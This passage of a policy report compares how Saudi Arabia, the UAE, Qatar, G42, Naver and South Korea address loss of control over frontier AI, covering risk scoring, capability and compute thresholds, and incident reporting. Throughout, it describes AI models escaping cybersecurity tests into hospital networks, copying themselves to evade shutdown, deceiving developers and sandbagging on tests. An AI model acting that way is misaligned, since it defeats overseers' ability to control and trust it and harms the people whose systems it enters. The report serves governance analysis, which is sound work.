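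A later passage calls for human oversight throughout a system's life cycle, with authorised users able to intervene in its decisions. SDAIA divides the life cycle into four phases: planning, preparing data, building the system, and putting it to use. Training and testing belong to the building phase, so the Saudi principles apply to the laboratory work that the Brazilian bill exempts. SDAIA also expects developers to check how a system behaves in emergencies and unexpected situations, and to build in mechanisms that prevent harm.

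But SDAIA seems to have had simpler technology in mind. It defines an AI system as a set of predictive models and algorithms that people can use to analyse data, predict the future or make decisions more easily. That definition fits software that forecasts hospital admissions better than it fits an agent that logs into computers and runs commands. SDAIA's separate definition of AI includes the ability to act, so a regulator could argue that agents are covered, but updating the definition of an AI system would make that argument unnecessary.

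The principles apply to every public, private and non-profit organisation that develops or adopts AI, and to individuals. SDAIA sorts systems into four levels of risk. It would not allow those with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, and high-risk systems must undergo conformity assessments. The oversight rule is worded as a duty, but for now it has roughly the force of a non-binding principle, because SDAIA measures compliance through voluntary registration and rewards participants with badges. A developer that never registered would escape this check.

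Some Gulf rules impose specific duties that can be checked. SDAIA's guideline on generative AI for government entities requires human review of all outputs, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. This makes clear who must act and when, and an auditor could ask for evidence of the review. In Qatar, the central bank's AI guideline of September 2024 requires financial firms to provide human oversight and to get approval before they introduce high-risk systems, so an official can refuse a system before it is used.

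Both rules suit tools that people consult, such as a chatbot that drafts letters for a ministry. They suit agents less well, because many of an agent's actions produce nothing for a reviewer to read.

### How the Saudi framework scores a catastrophe

Saudi Arabia moved beyond general principles in 2026 with a national framework for managing AI risks. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* dates the framework's publication to April, while Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates its adoption to 14 July. The framework is for all government and private organisations in the country and covers large language models.

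According to Gowling WLG's summary, SDAIA includes "loss of human control" among the risks that organisations should look for. SDAIA lists it under human-machine interaction, next to over-reliance and excessive trust, so it presumably meant passive loss of control. Another category, on safety and limitations, includes systems doing things they were not meant to do and risks from several systems working together, which are closer to active loss of control. A company that followed these categories might leave loss of control to its training department as a problem of staff attitudes, and never ask its engineers whether the system could resist them.

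An organisation rates the likelihood and impact of each risk it finds on four-level scales, from 1 to 4, and multiplies the two ratings. A score of 1 or 2 is low, 3 to 6 is medium, 8 to 12 is high, and 16 is catastrophic. The top level of impact, also called catastrophic, covers threats to public safety, loss of basic rights and large leaks of sensitive data. A risk with that impact is rated medium overall at the lowest likelihood, high at the two middle levels, and catastrophic only at the highest.

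| Chance per year | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1% | 1 | 4 | 4 | Medium |
| 1–10% | 2 | 4 | 8 | High |
| 10–50% | 3 | 4 | 12 | High |
| 50% or more | 4 | 4 | 16 | Catastrophic |

A threat to public safety therefore counts as catastrophic only if it has at least a 50% chance of occurring within a year. If its chance is just under 1%, it gets a medium rating. That is a mild rating, which SDAIA also gives to all eight risks in its worked example, where a government agency uses a language model to draft memos and summaries and a person checks everything. Yet a risk of 1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade.

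Multiplying likelihood by impact is standard in risk management. It works tolerably for frequent, moderate losses but badly for loss of control, which may be improbable in any one system and impossible to reverse. Organisations are also supposed to consider whether similar problems have happened before, which lowers the score further because no system has yet caused loss of control in the strict sense. SDAIA could fix the problem by requiring special treatment for any catastrophic impact, however unlikely.

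The framework does better on stopping a system. After applying safeguards, each with an owner responsible for it, an organisation reassesses the remaining risk and formally decides whether to approve the system, limit it or stop it. But the organisation makes this decision itself, and it may accept a risk that falls within its own limits. That is reasonable when the organisation would bear the loss, but if its model breaks into another company's computers, the loss falls on a company that never agreed to those limits.

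At the framework's launch, SDAIA noted that AI risks may appear unexpectedly and be difficult to explain or reproduce, according to Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks*. Gowling WLG adds that tests in controlled settings rarely capture real conditions. The firm regards the framework as a flexible guide without rules for testing models, but expects it to influence future enforcement and liability. A Saudi court might one day ask why a company never assessed a risk that the framework lists.

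### General AI and official statements

SDAIA has also studied general AI directly, in *Foresight on the Governance of Artificial General Intelligence*. According to Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Study Discloses Revolution of Artificial General Intelligence*, the paper raises concerns about rapid advances without adequate regulation and finds that no frameworks exist specifically for regulating general AI. It reports that some experts expect general AI by 2030 and others between 2040 and 2060, and it treats superintelligence as a separate category.

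This is a more thoughtful starting point than the Russian code's clause on strong AI. But the newspaper's account focuses on the opportunities, including scientific breakthroughs, economic growth and the $500 billion Stargate project in the United States. It mentions Saudi efforts to develop regulation but no specific obligation for developers of general AI. If SDAIA believes such systems could arrive by 2030, it has little time to write such an obligation.

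The authority knows the research on loss of control. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia contributes to preparing first international report on AI safety* (2025) describes its contribution to the first International AI Safety Report, which included recommendations on digital governance and on balancing innovation with responsibility. A year later SDAIA's president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, attended the AI summit in New Delhi. In Arab News' *SDAIA president says Saudi Arabia is building an integrated AI ecosystem* (2026), he speaks of making AI a "trusted national capability" and of using it to improve government services, competitiveness and quality of life. Trust in this sense is mainly about getting people and businesses to adopt AI. A government can pursue it and also worry about loss of control, but pursuing it does not commit the government to act on that risk.

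A slowdown in frontier development would be awkward for both governments, which have invested heavily in computing centres and need customers to fill them. Their losses would be limited, however, because companies also need a great deal of computing power to run existing models, and a pause on training larger ones could leave that business intact.

### American chips in the desert

The scale of these investments makes the Gulf more important to AI than its own models would. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Emirati technology company that has published a safety framework, was to build the campus. A 1-gigawatt section called Stargate UAE would serve OpenAI and its partners, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

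The same month, Saudi Arabia launched its own AI company, Humain, owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund. Humain and the American chip designer Nvidia announced plans to build up to 500 megawatts of computing centres over five years, using several hundred thousand Nvidia chips.

Neither country can buy the most advanced American chips without the US government's permission. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. The UAE had promised in May to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the transfer of American technology to unauthorised users, above all in China.

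The announced terms of these two deals cover who gets the chips and who can use them. They do not require anyone to test whether a model evades shutdown or to report an escape. The detailed conditions are not public and may go further. Earlier arrangements used broader language. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the companies gave the US and UAE governments binding assurances about the responsible development of AI as well as its security. That September, the two countries' national security advisers spoke of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and planned a memorandum on cooperation, according to the UAE Embassy's *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). "Responsible" and "safe" could both include loss of control, but neither term would have much effect without specific obligations.

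Security terms can still reduce loss-of-control risk, even if that isn't their purpose. Strict limits on how much data can leave a computing centre make it harder for a spy to steal a model's weights (the parameters needed to run it), and harder for the model to copy itself to another server. Checks on who is using the chips also make it harder for an escaped copy to find somewhere to run. The protection is incomplete because guards and firewalls are mostly designed to stop outsiders, and an agent that engineers have given passwords and internet access is already an authorised user.

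An American laboratory could rent servers in Abu Dhabi for the kind of cybersecurity test that went wrong in 2026. If its model escaped and entered the computers of a hospital in Jeddah, the campus operator could stop the test by cutting the power or the network connection. India and Brazil would have no such practical means of stopping a test in California. The shutdown would fail only if the model had already copied itself elsewhere or if nobody told the operator in time. The second is quite possible, since data centres do not normally monitor what their customers' programs are doing.

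It is less clear who has the authority to order a shutdown. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, also chairs G42, so the government could probably have the servers shut down by calling the company. But the customer would be American, and the UAE depends on Washington for its next shipment of chips, so an official might hesitate for hours before shutting down the customer's servers. The US Commerce Department could withhold future export licences, but that would not switch off chips that were already running.

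The UAE charter contains no duty to warn the hospital, so it would have to rely on somebody's goodwill to learn what had happened. Under the Saudi principles, organisations should record failures and breaches and inform those affected and the authorities, as the relevant laws provide, but these principles probably do not apply to a laboratory working in Abu Dhabi.

Washington and the Gulf governments already negotiate over who may enter data centres and who may use the machines inside. They could use the same agreements to require the operator to disconnect a test if a model escapes, without waiting for political approval, and to require the laboratory to warn the owners of any system the model has entered.

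## Capability thresholds in company codes: G42 and Naver

G42, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus, also develops its own AI models. In February 2025 it promised to stop developing a model under certain conditions, a commitment more specific than anything in the UAE's charter. Eight months earlier Naver, which runs South Korea's best-known search engine, published rules that named loss of control as one of two main risks.

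Both companies' documents are of the kind usually called frontier safety frameworks. Most of these rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of tested ability at which a developer has promised, or is obliged, to add safeguards or stop. Russia's industry code has no capability thresholds and no test for recognising strong AI.

### How a framework works

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' documents and shows that most follow a similar sequence.

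1. The developer describes a path to catastrophe, such as a criminal using a model to attack a power grid.
2. It works out what a model would have to be able to do for this to happen, and makes that ability the threshold.
3. It tests its models for the ability, before release and often during training. Testers have to try hard, with careful prompts, extra training and software tools, because a half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is.
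4. If a model gets close to the threshold, the developer strengthens its protection against theft of the model's weights and limits what users can get the model to do.
5. If the safeguards are not ready in time, the developer holds back the release or stops development.

Capability thresholds are useful because a company decides what would be too dangerous before it has a finished product and a launch date, and outsiders can hold it to that decision. They work best for misuse, because testers can check whether a model can write a working cyberattack.

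Loss of control is harder to test for. A model capable of undermining oversight might also deliberately do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Ability is also only one of the three factors in the International AI Safety Report, and testing it provides little evidence of how a model tends to behave.

Some companies have written relevant thresholds anyway. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement includes achieving a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Small companies can address the subject too. Magic, an American start-up, covers models that could copy themselves and keep themselves running.

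### The promises made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. Four more companies joined later.

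Seven of the 20 companies are based outside Europe and North America. The table combines a note on Samsung by METR (2025) with the list of missing frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

| Signatory | Based in | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Published in February 2025 |
| Naver | South Korea | Published in June 2024, new version in July 2026 |
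| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | A similar document, which METR does not count as a framework |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | None at the time of the study |
| Zhipu AI | China | None at the time of the study |
| MiniMax | China | None at the time of the study |
| 01.AI | China | None at the time of the study |

No company from Russia, India, Brazil or Saudi Arabia signed the Seoul commitments. Outside China, the most serious gap is at the Technology Innovation Institute, because it cannot recall its open Falcon models. The UAE's own documents contain no test for risky releases, and the institute promised in Seoul to write one.

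### G42's two thresholds

G42 wrote its *Frontier AI Safety Framework* with help from METR and from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. The framework has two thresholds. A model reaches the biological threshold if it would let someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, or if it would help design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. It reaches the cybersecurity threshold if it can automate powerful cyberattacks that could cause critical damage.

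G42 tests in two stages, starting with public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If these cannot rule out a dangerous level of skill, it runs deeper tests meant to bring out everything the model can do. In cybersecurity, the model attacks examples of secured targets "in a safe environment". As Stelling and colleagues point out, G42 does not give the benchmark score that would concern it, so its experts would have to use their judgement.

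G42 also presumes that one of its models is below a capability threshold if it does worse on the relevant benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below that threshold. This saves a smaller developer a lot of work. It is reasonable for weapons and cyberattacks, where the danger comes from a model's skill, but it would not be for misalignment, because a weaker model can be just as inclined as a stronger one to pursue the wrong goal.

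Both thresholds require the second of four levels of safeguards, which G42 is supposed to have in place before a model reaches either threshold. The security safeguards must make it highly unlikely that a criminal group or a hostile state could steal the model's weights. They include restricting access by role and location, and separating the systems that hold the weights from the rest of the network. The deployment safeguards should prevent even a determined user from getting reliable weapons advice, so G42 filters requests and answers, and gives new models to trusted users first.

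G42 must restrict a model's release if it can't reach the required deployment level, and pause the model's development if it can't reach the required security level. Once a model crosses a threshold, the company has to define a more advanced threshold with stronger safeguards. The highest of the four levels has goals but no specific measures yet.

G42's promise to pause is stricter than those of some American companies. Anthropic removed its own commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026 and published a long explanation. But G42 also gives up less by making the promise. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies behind the frontier may find ambitious commitments easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

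### A possible third threshold

G42 has no threshold for loss of control, though it initially considered autonomous operation in specialised fields. After working with METR and SaferAI on its list of capabilities, it prioritised them by potential impact and how feasible they were to measure. The second criterion is practical, but it works against including loss of control, which is hard to measure.

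Cohere, a Canadian developer, used a similar argument to reject the risk altogether, on the grounds that research on autonomy and self-replication was still immature. G42 left the question open, saying it "may also add" a threshold for systems that make unsupervised decisions with critical implications, for example in health care or defence. Such a threshold would mainly address passive loss of control, as when a hospital lets a model choose treatments without a doctor. G42 would need different wording to cover a model that evades its engineers.

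A G42 press release in February 2025 listed "autonomous decision-making risks" among those with clear thresholds, but the framework sets no clear threshold for them.

G42 said it might monitor more capabilities in response to near misses at the company or elsewhere in the industry, recommendations from trusted experts, or changes in industry standards. The 2026 incidents were at least near misses, so by its own criteria G42 has good reason to reconsider a threshold for autonomy. G42 still offered the framework on its website in May 2026, around the time those incidents began.

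### The board and the audits

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees G42's most advanced models. Its four members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. At least every six months, they receive a report on the models' capabilities. G42 also promised independent internal audits, annual external audits and a way for employees to report breaches anonymously.

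All four board members are G42 executives, so the external audits are the main independent check. But the audits are meant to verify that G42 follows its framework, so an auditor could find the company fully compliant without asking whether the framework covers the right risks.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether G42 runs the tests. The six-monthly reports are internal, and the model cards it promised to publish cover performance on public benchmarks. G42 also launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, an open platform for assessing models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to MEA Tech Watch's *G42 Publishes Frontier AI Safety Framework to Guide Responsible AI Development*. The platform suggests that G42 can run the first stage of its tests, but does not show that it has applied the thresholds to its own models. The annual transparency reports it promised would be a good place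 to show this.

### Naver's quarterly tests

Naver published its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the Seoul summit. It divided the risks into misuse and loss of control, and defined loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". This definition is narrower than the Safety Report's, because a system that nobody could bring back under control might devastate one region without disempowering humanity. In a blog post that August, Naver (2024) described something closer to passive loss of control, in which people give AI too much power or leave decisions to it altogether.

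Naver's framework sorts AI systems into three types by technological level: "hyperscale", frontier and future. Naver aimed to test frontier systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. It planned no regular tests for hyperscale systems and put off deciding about tests for future ones.

A sixfold increase in performance is difficult to interpret. A model that already answers 20% of a test's questions correctly cannot improve sixfold, since it would have to answer 120% correctly. Naver also suggested using the amount of computation as an indicator, which makes more sense of the rule. A model trained with six times as much computation as its predecessor would get a new evaluation immediately.

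Naver set a clear testing schedule but did not specify what testers should look for, what results would be alarming, or how it would respond to them. METR lists Naver as one of three companies, out of 12, without capability thresholds and one of four without conditions for halting development.

Naver did write decision rules for misuse.

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
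| General-purpose system | Release it and monitor it | Withhold it until further safeguards are in place |
| Special-purpose system | Release it to authorised users only | Do not release it |

The company could have extended this table to loss of control by adding a rule for models that fail a quarterly test. It would still have needed a separate rule for development, because all four of the table's outcomes concern release.

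Naver has a stronger decision-making process than G42, where executives oversee the framework. At Naver, staff from different teams discuss risks at a Future AI Center, a working group chooses which risks to raise with the board, and the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Directors are usually further removed than executives from the pressure to launch a product.

The testing that Naver described in 2024 mostly covered harmful content. That April it held a public event where participants tried to provoke language models into bad answers in seven areas, including discrimination, disinformation and cyberattacks. Such exercises are useful but do not test whether a model would resist being shut down.

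### Naver drops the subject

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, dated 7 July 2026, does not mention loss of control, the quarterly tests or the sixfold rule. Naver built the new version on the misuse risks in the 2024 document, which it now calls a beta.

Naver aims to protect three groups (users, other members of society, and the businesses and others in its "AI service ecosystem") from three kinds of harm: threats to life and physical safety, economic harm, and unjust discrimination. The safety measures for a service depend on its field, how broadly people use it and its likely impact. The strictest rules apply to high-impact services in fields that South Korea's AI law singles out. These services are assessed before launch and tested further afterwards.

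Naver explains the change by saying that AI safety now depends on services as well as models. It combines its own models with other companies' in search, shopping and other products, and the same model may need different safeguards in each. This is sensible for a company with tens of millions of users, but it narrowed Naver's coverage of loss of control, because a model can misbehave before it becomes part of any service, as several did that summer. Edaily, a South Korean news outlet, described the change as an expansion from individual models to services that use several of them.

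The new version does improve how Naver organises its safety work. In March 2026 the company set up an AI Safety Center that works on the subject full time, and the board still makes the final decisions. Naver also acknowledges that AI agents increasingly reason and act on their own within limits that users set, and promises to look for risks that it needs to define. Loss of control is an obvious candidate, and Naver already has a definition of it.

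### How the frameworks scored

In a SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas and gave lower scores for vague promises such as "we may consider". They scored Naver on its 2024 framework.

| | G42 | Naver | Median of 12 | Highest |
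|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 24% | 10% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |
| Identifying risks | 17% | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 18% | 7% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Treating risks | 24% | 8% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 38% | 18% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Measures against loss of control (part of treating risks) | 2% | 0% | 6% | 30% (OpenAI) |

G42 came third, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. They published the quotations and reasoning behind every mark, and they were not generous to G42 on loss of control. Still, SaferAI's help made the framework more likely to contain what SaferAI looks for.

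G42's position also depends a good deal on its governance score. Without it, G42's average would be about 20%, and Naver's about 7%. The assessment covered only what the companies wrote, so a company with good practices but a thin document would score badly, and one that ignored its own detailed document would score well.

The low marks on loss of control are the most important result for governments considering borrowing from these frameworks. The researchers looked for ways to show that a model is safe even when it might be capable of undermining control. Naver named the risk but scored zero because it offered no such measures or plans to develop them. The leading American companies mostly described research still to be done. Anthropic promised to develop an "affirmative case" for safety without explaining how, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching approaches.

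A company that adopted the best provision on each criterion from any of the 12 would score 54% overall, three times the median. A ministry could therefore write a fairly good rule on board oversight or the protection of weights by copying published company provisions, but it would find much less to copy on loss of control.

### An escape during a safety test

G42's deeper cybersecurity tests resemble the exercises from which models escaped in 2026. One of its models could, for example, be attacking practice targets in Abu Dhabi, find an internet connection that should have been closed, and enter the computers of a hospital in Muscat.

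G42's threshold might bring in stronger safeguards too late. The company is supposed to have its second-level safeguards ready before a model reaches the threshold, but it relies on tests to learn how close the model is. If the model has improved faster than expected, the test may take place under weaker protection. The safeguards are also designed to keep dangerous abilities from human "bad actors", though dividing up the network could help contain a model too.

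The framework is more useful once the model is out. G42 planned to detect incidents automatically, have people review them, and quickly limit access to the model from inside or outside the company. Its executives can order a halt, and its engineers can carry one out on the company's own servers. However, the plan focuses on harmful outputs, such as dangerous advice to a user, and would need to cover harmful actions too. G42 would share non-sensitive information with the relevant government bodies and more detail with the UAE government, but it did not specifically promise to warn the owner of a system that its model had entered.

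If G42 broke its promises, the penalty would probably be embarrassment. California can fine large frontier developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The UAE government has informal influence over G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, but he might not want to publicise the company's failure.

G42 also wrote its thresholds for its own models, so they would not apply to a model belonging to an American customer renting servers on the campus. G42 could extend its incident plan to customers without waiting for a new agreement between governments, and could require them to report escapes promptly as a condition of renting the servers.

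Suppose a model that Naver is testing gets into the computers of a clinic in Busan. Under the 2024 framework, the escape would probably count as one of the "signs of alarm" that Naver said it was looking for. The working group could take it to the board, but the written rules only cover when the directors should withhold a release.

Under the 2026 version, the clinic's patients are among the members of society whose lives and safety Naver wants to protect. But the company assesses services, and a model under test may not be part of one yet. Naver's promises about communication would not cover the clinic either, because they apply only to users. The board would still have the authority to stop the test, but someone would have to tell it in time. Naver already requires an assessment before it launches its riskiest services, and extending that requirement to its riskiest tests would close much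 of the gap.

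## Compute thresholds and safety institutes: South Korea, Japan and Singapore

Unlike Naver's safety framework, which the company's board can change at any time, South Korea's AI Basic Act is law. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the Act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first, although the European Union's duties for the largest general-purpose models had applied since August 2025 and California's law had taken effect three weeks before Korea's. Korea still went further than India, Russia or the Gulf states, none of which has a law imposing safety duties on the developers of frontier models.

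Unlike G42's framework, which depends on what a model can do in a test, the Korean rules depend largely on a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model.

### Ten to the twenty-sixth

Article 32 of the Act contains the safety duties, and a presidential decree sets three conditions for them. Kim (2026), in *Frontier AI Comes Inside the Regulatory Framework*, explains that a system must meet all three. Its training must have used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations in total, it must use the most advanced AI technology, and it must pose a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. An operation is one simple calculation, such as an addition or multiplication.

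Engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, announced a model with 519 billion parameters at the end of 2025. Only about 33 billion of them work on any one token, and these are the ones that count. If the company trained it on 15 trillion tokens, an assumed but realistic figure, the estimate would be:

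6 × (33 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>

This is about 3% of the threshold, so the model would not fall under Article 32. Even if it used all 519 billion parameters for every token, the total would be about 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, less than half the threshold. A model that used a trillion parameters for every token and trained on 20 trillion tokens would reach 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. It would meet the first condition, and the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, would have to consider the other two.

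The formula covers only the main training run. According to BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, the ministry was consulting in August 2026 on a binding notice that would also count later fine-tuning and data preparation. Developers could exclude computation that made no real contribution to the model's performance. BSA complained that the draft did not define a real contribution, and the complaint is fair, because a model at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> could fall above or below the threshold depending on the definition. Counting the later stages makes sense for loss of control, because developers often train a model to act as an agent at those stages.

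Jie reports that in January the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. But the research group Epoch AI had already estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took well over 10<sup>26</sup> operations. So the government either doubted such estimates or thought the largest models failed one of the other conditions. If it was the latter, officials have a lot of discretion, and the threshold gives companies less certainty than its precision suggests.

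### The duties above the threshold

The developer of a covered model must find, assess and reduce its risks throughout the model's life. Under the ministry's guidelines, as Eichen describes them in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, people independent of the development, business and marketing teams should carry out the assessment, and the company should update it every quarter. The company has three months to send its documents to the ministry after determining that a model meets the criteria.

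It must also watch for safety incidents and respond to them. Under the guidelines, it must report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its first response within seven days, and report how it resolved the matter within 15 days. The guidelines' examples of incidents include major malfunctions and "loss of control", though the Act itself does not mention loss of control.

How much weight this has depends on the type of document. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* ranks the Act first, then the decree, then the notices, and finally the guidelines, which are not binding. The draft notice would make the reporting deadlines binding, but it defines an incident more generally, as a failure of the AI, or something similar, that leads to actual harm to life, safety or basic rights, or to serious harm to public safety.

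BSA wanted the ministry to limit reports to concrete and severe harm, such as death, serious injury or major property damage. It argued that companies would otherwise report trivial errors, making it hard for officials to find the important cases. That is a real danger with chatbots that make thousands of small mistakes a day. But most of the evidence on loss of control comes from incidents in which nobody was hurt, and BSA's definition would exclude nearly all of them. California's law, which BSA cites as a model, partly addresses this problem. Its reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade control, even if nobody is injured, provided that the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

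The penalties are light. Jie reports that the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300) and that the ministry can impose it only on a company that ignores an order to correct a violation. California's maximum is about 50 times as large. The ministry also promised not to investigate or sanction companies for at least a year, and it may extend this grace period. Eichen points out that it can still legally issue corrective orders during that time. A company might obey such an order to protect its reputation in Korea, but the fine gives it little additional reason to comply.

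The Act also sets duties for "high-impact" AI, which work much like Brazil's rules for high-risk uses. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists areas including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear safety and loan assessments. Developers of these systems must build in an emergency stop, and the companies using them must be able to pause or disable them. A system generally does not count as high-impact if a person with proper authority actually reviews its output and makes the final decision. This exemption is reasonable for a tool that scores job applicants, but it also removes the emergency-stop duty for a system capable of misleading its reviewer, which might need one. According to Jie, the government thought in January that no domestic service was in this category either.

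### What computation does not measure

The threshold's main weakness is that training computation is only a rough guide to capability. Better methods and data let developers get more from the same amount of computation, so a model trained in 2026 may outperform one that used several times as much in 2023. A small model can learn from a larger model's answers, and a developer can improve a finished model's results by letting it run for longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the training total. The total also does not measure a model's propensity to act against human control.

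The three conditions make this worse because all of them must apply. The second and third can exempt a large but harmless model, but they cannot bring in a dangerous one that used only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Union avoids this problem because it presumes that models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose systemic risk and lets the European Commission designate smaller ones.

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) called the threshold a blunt instrument and proposed testing the performance of deployed systems instead. The ministry would learn more about a model from such tests than from the amount of compute used to train it. But a regulator that waited until deployment would have been too late for the 2026 incidents.

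Compute thresholds still have two advantages. Developers know roughly how much computation they will use before training begins, so they can prepare. The figure is also hard to game, because a model might deliberately underperform on a capability test but can't reduce the amount of computation used to train it. Thresholds are most useful for deciding which models to test, but they don't reliably show which models are safe.

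South Korean politicians have proposed changes that would help. Ahn (2026), in *From High-Risk AI Management to Relaxed Labelling*, counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. One, from the conservative lawmaker Kim Sung-won and colleagues, would let the state designate models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, which could cover dangerous models below the threshold. Another, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and colleagues, would have companies set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems, the kind of access that made the escapes possible. *AI Legislation to Put Revision of Existing Laws First* (Kim, 2026) reports that the president's AI strategy council decided in November to revise existing laws before writing new ones, so amendments like these fit the government's plans.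 A working group that includes BSA is also expected to review whether the threshold is still appropriate.

The most explicit Korean text on loss of control has no legal force. In an explanatory note to the government's *AI Ethics Principles* (2026), dated 21 August, officials warn that as AI becomes more autonomous, it may deliberately deceive people, evade human control, and copy and spread itself regardless of what people intend. This warning is much closer to the strict definition than anything in the Indian guidelines or the Gulf principles. In another note, officials ask suppliers to limit what their systems can access, and to be able to detect and respond when a system exceeds its authority. But they added that the notes do not create new duties. Experts quoted in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) saw the principles as a broad declaration of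 values. The government has promised checklists, and questions about deception and self-copying would fit well in one for developers.

### From a laboratory in Seongnam to a hospital in Daegu

Suppose a South Korean company is testing the hacking skills of a model trained with 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the model breaks into a hospital's computers. The first condition is met, and the intrusion is strong evidence for the third. If the model had been trained with half as much computation, Article 32 would not apply, even though the harm to the hospital would be the same.

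The company might argue that the Act did not yet cover it, because the Act defines an AI developer as an entity that "develops and provides" AI, as Eichen notes, and nobody outside the company was using this model. The argument is weaker if the company already sells other models, because that makes it a developer, and a developer's duties apply throughout a covered model's life, including training. The word "provides" also causes problems outside AI laboratories. According to Kim (2026), in *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?*, the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned at a seminar in November that a bank assessing loans with its own AI might claim that it provides loans, not AI. Kang wanted the law to settle the point. Adding a sentence that covers models a developer has trained but not released would settle it for laboratories too.

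If the Act does apply, the company should report the escape to the ministry within 24 hours. The guidelines name loss of control, and the escape would qualify even under the draft notice's definition, because access to patients' records would infringe their privacy, a basic right in Korea's constitution. The 24 hours begin when the company learns of the incident, so a company that doesn't check its logs could go weeks without reporting it. The safety duties also do not require the company to tell the hospital.

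The ministry could investigate a suspected breach of the safety duties, according to the South Korean law firm Shin & Kim. The ministry could then order the company to stop or correct a violation. But if the company had assessed its risks, reported on time and still lost track of its model, there might be no violation to stop. Brazil's bill would let the authority take preventive measures when it feared irreparable harm, and the Korean Act needs a similar power. The hospital would have to rely on ordinary law for compensation. Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, told the November seminar that the Act does not deal adequately with redress or with dividing responsibility between companies.

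Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* notes that the law applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so it can reach a developer in California. A laboratory with many Korean customers could hardly deny that its models affect them. But the hospital was harmed by a model it did not use, and if the laboratory had no business in Korea, it could reasonably argue that the Act did not apply. Extending the clause to anyone in Korea affected by an AI system would remove this doubt.

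Foreign companies without an address in Korea must also appoint a representative there if they have total revenue above 1 trillion won, revenue from AI services above 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users in the country. This would give the ministry a contact in an emergency, but it still could not shut down a server in California, and a $20,300 fine would be trivial for a frontier laboratory. The ministry would have to rely on the company's wish to stay on good terms with the government of a valuable market.

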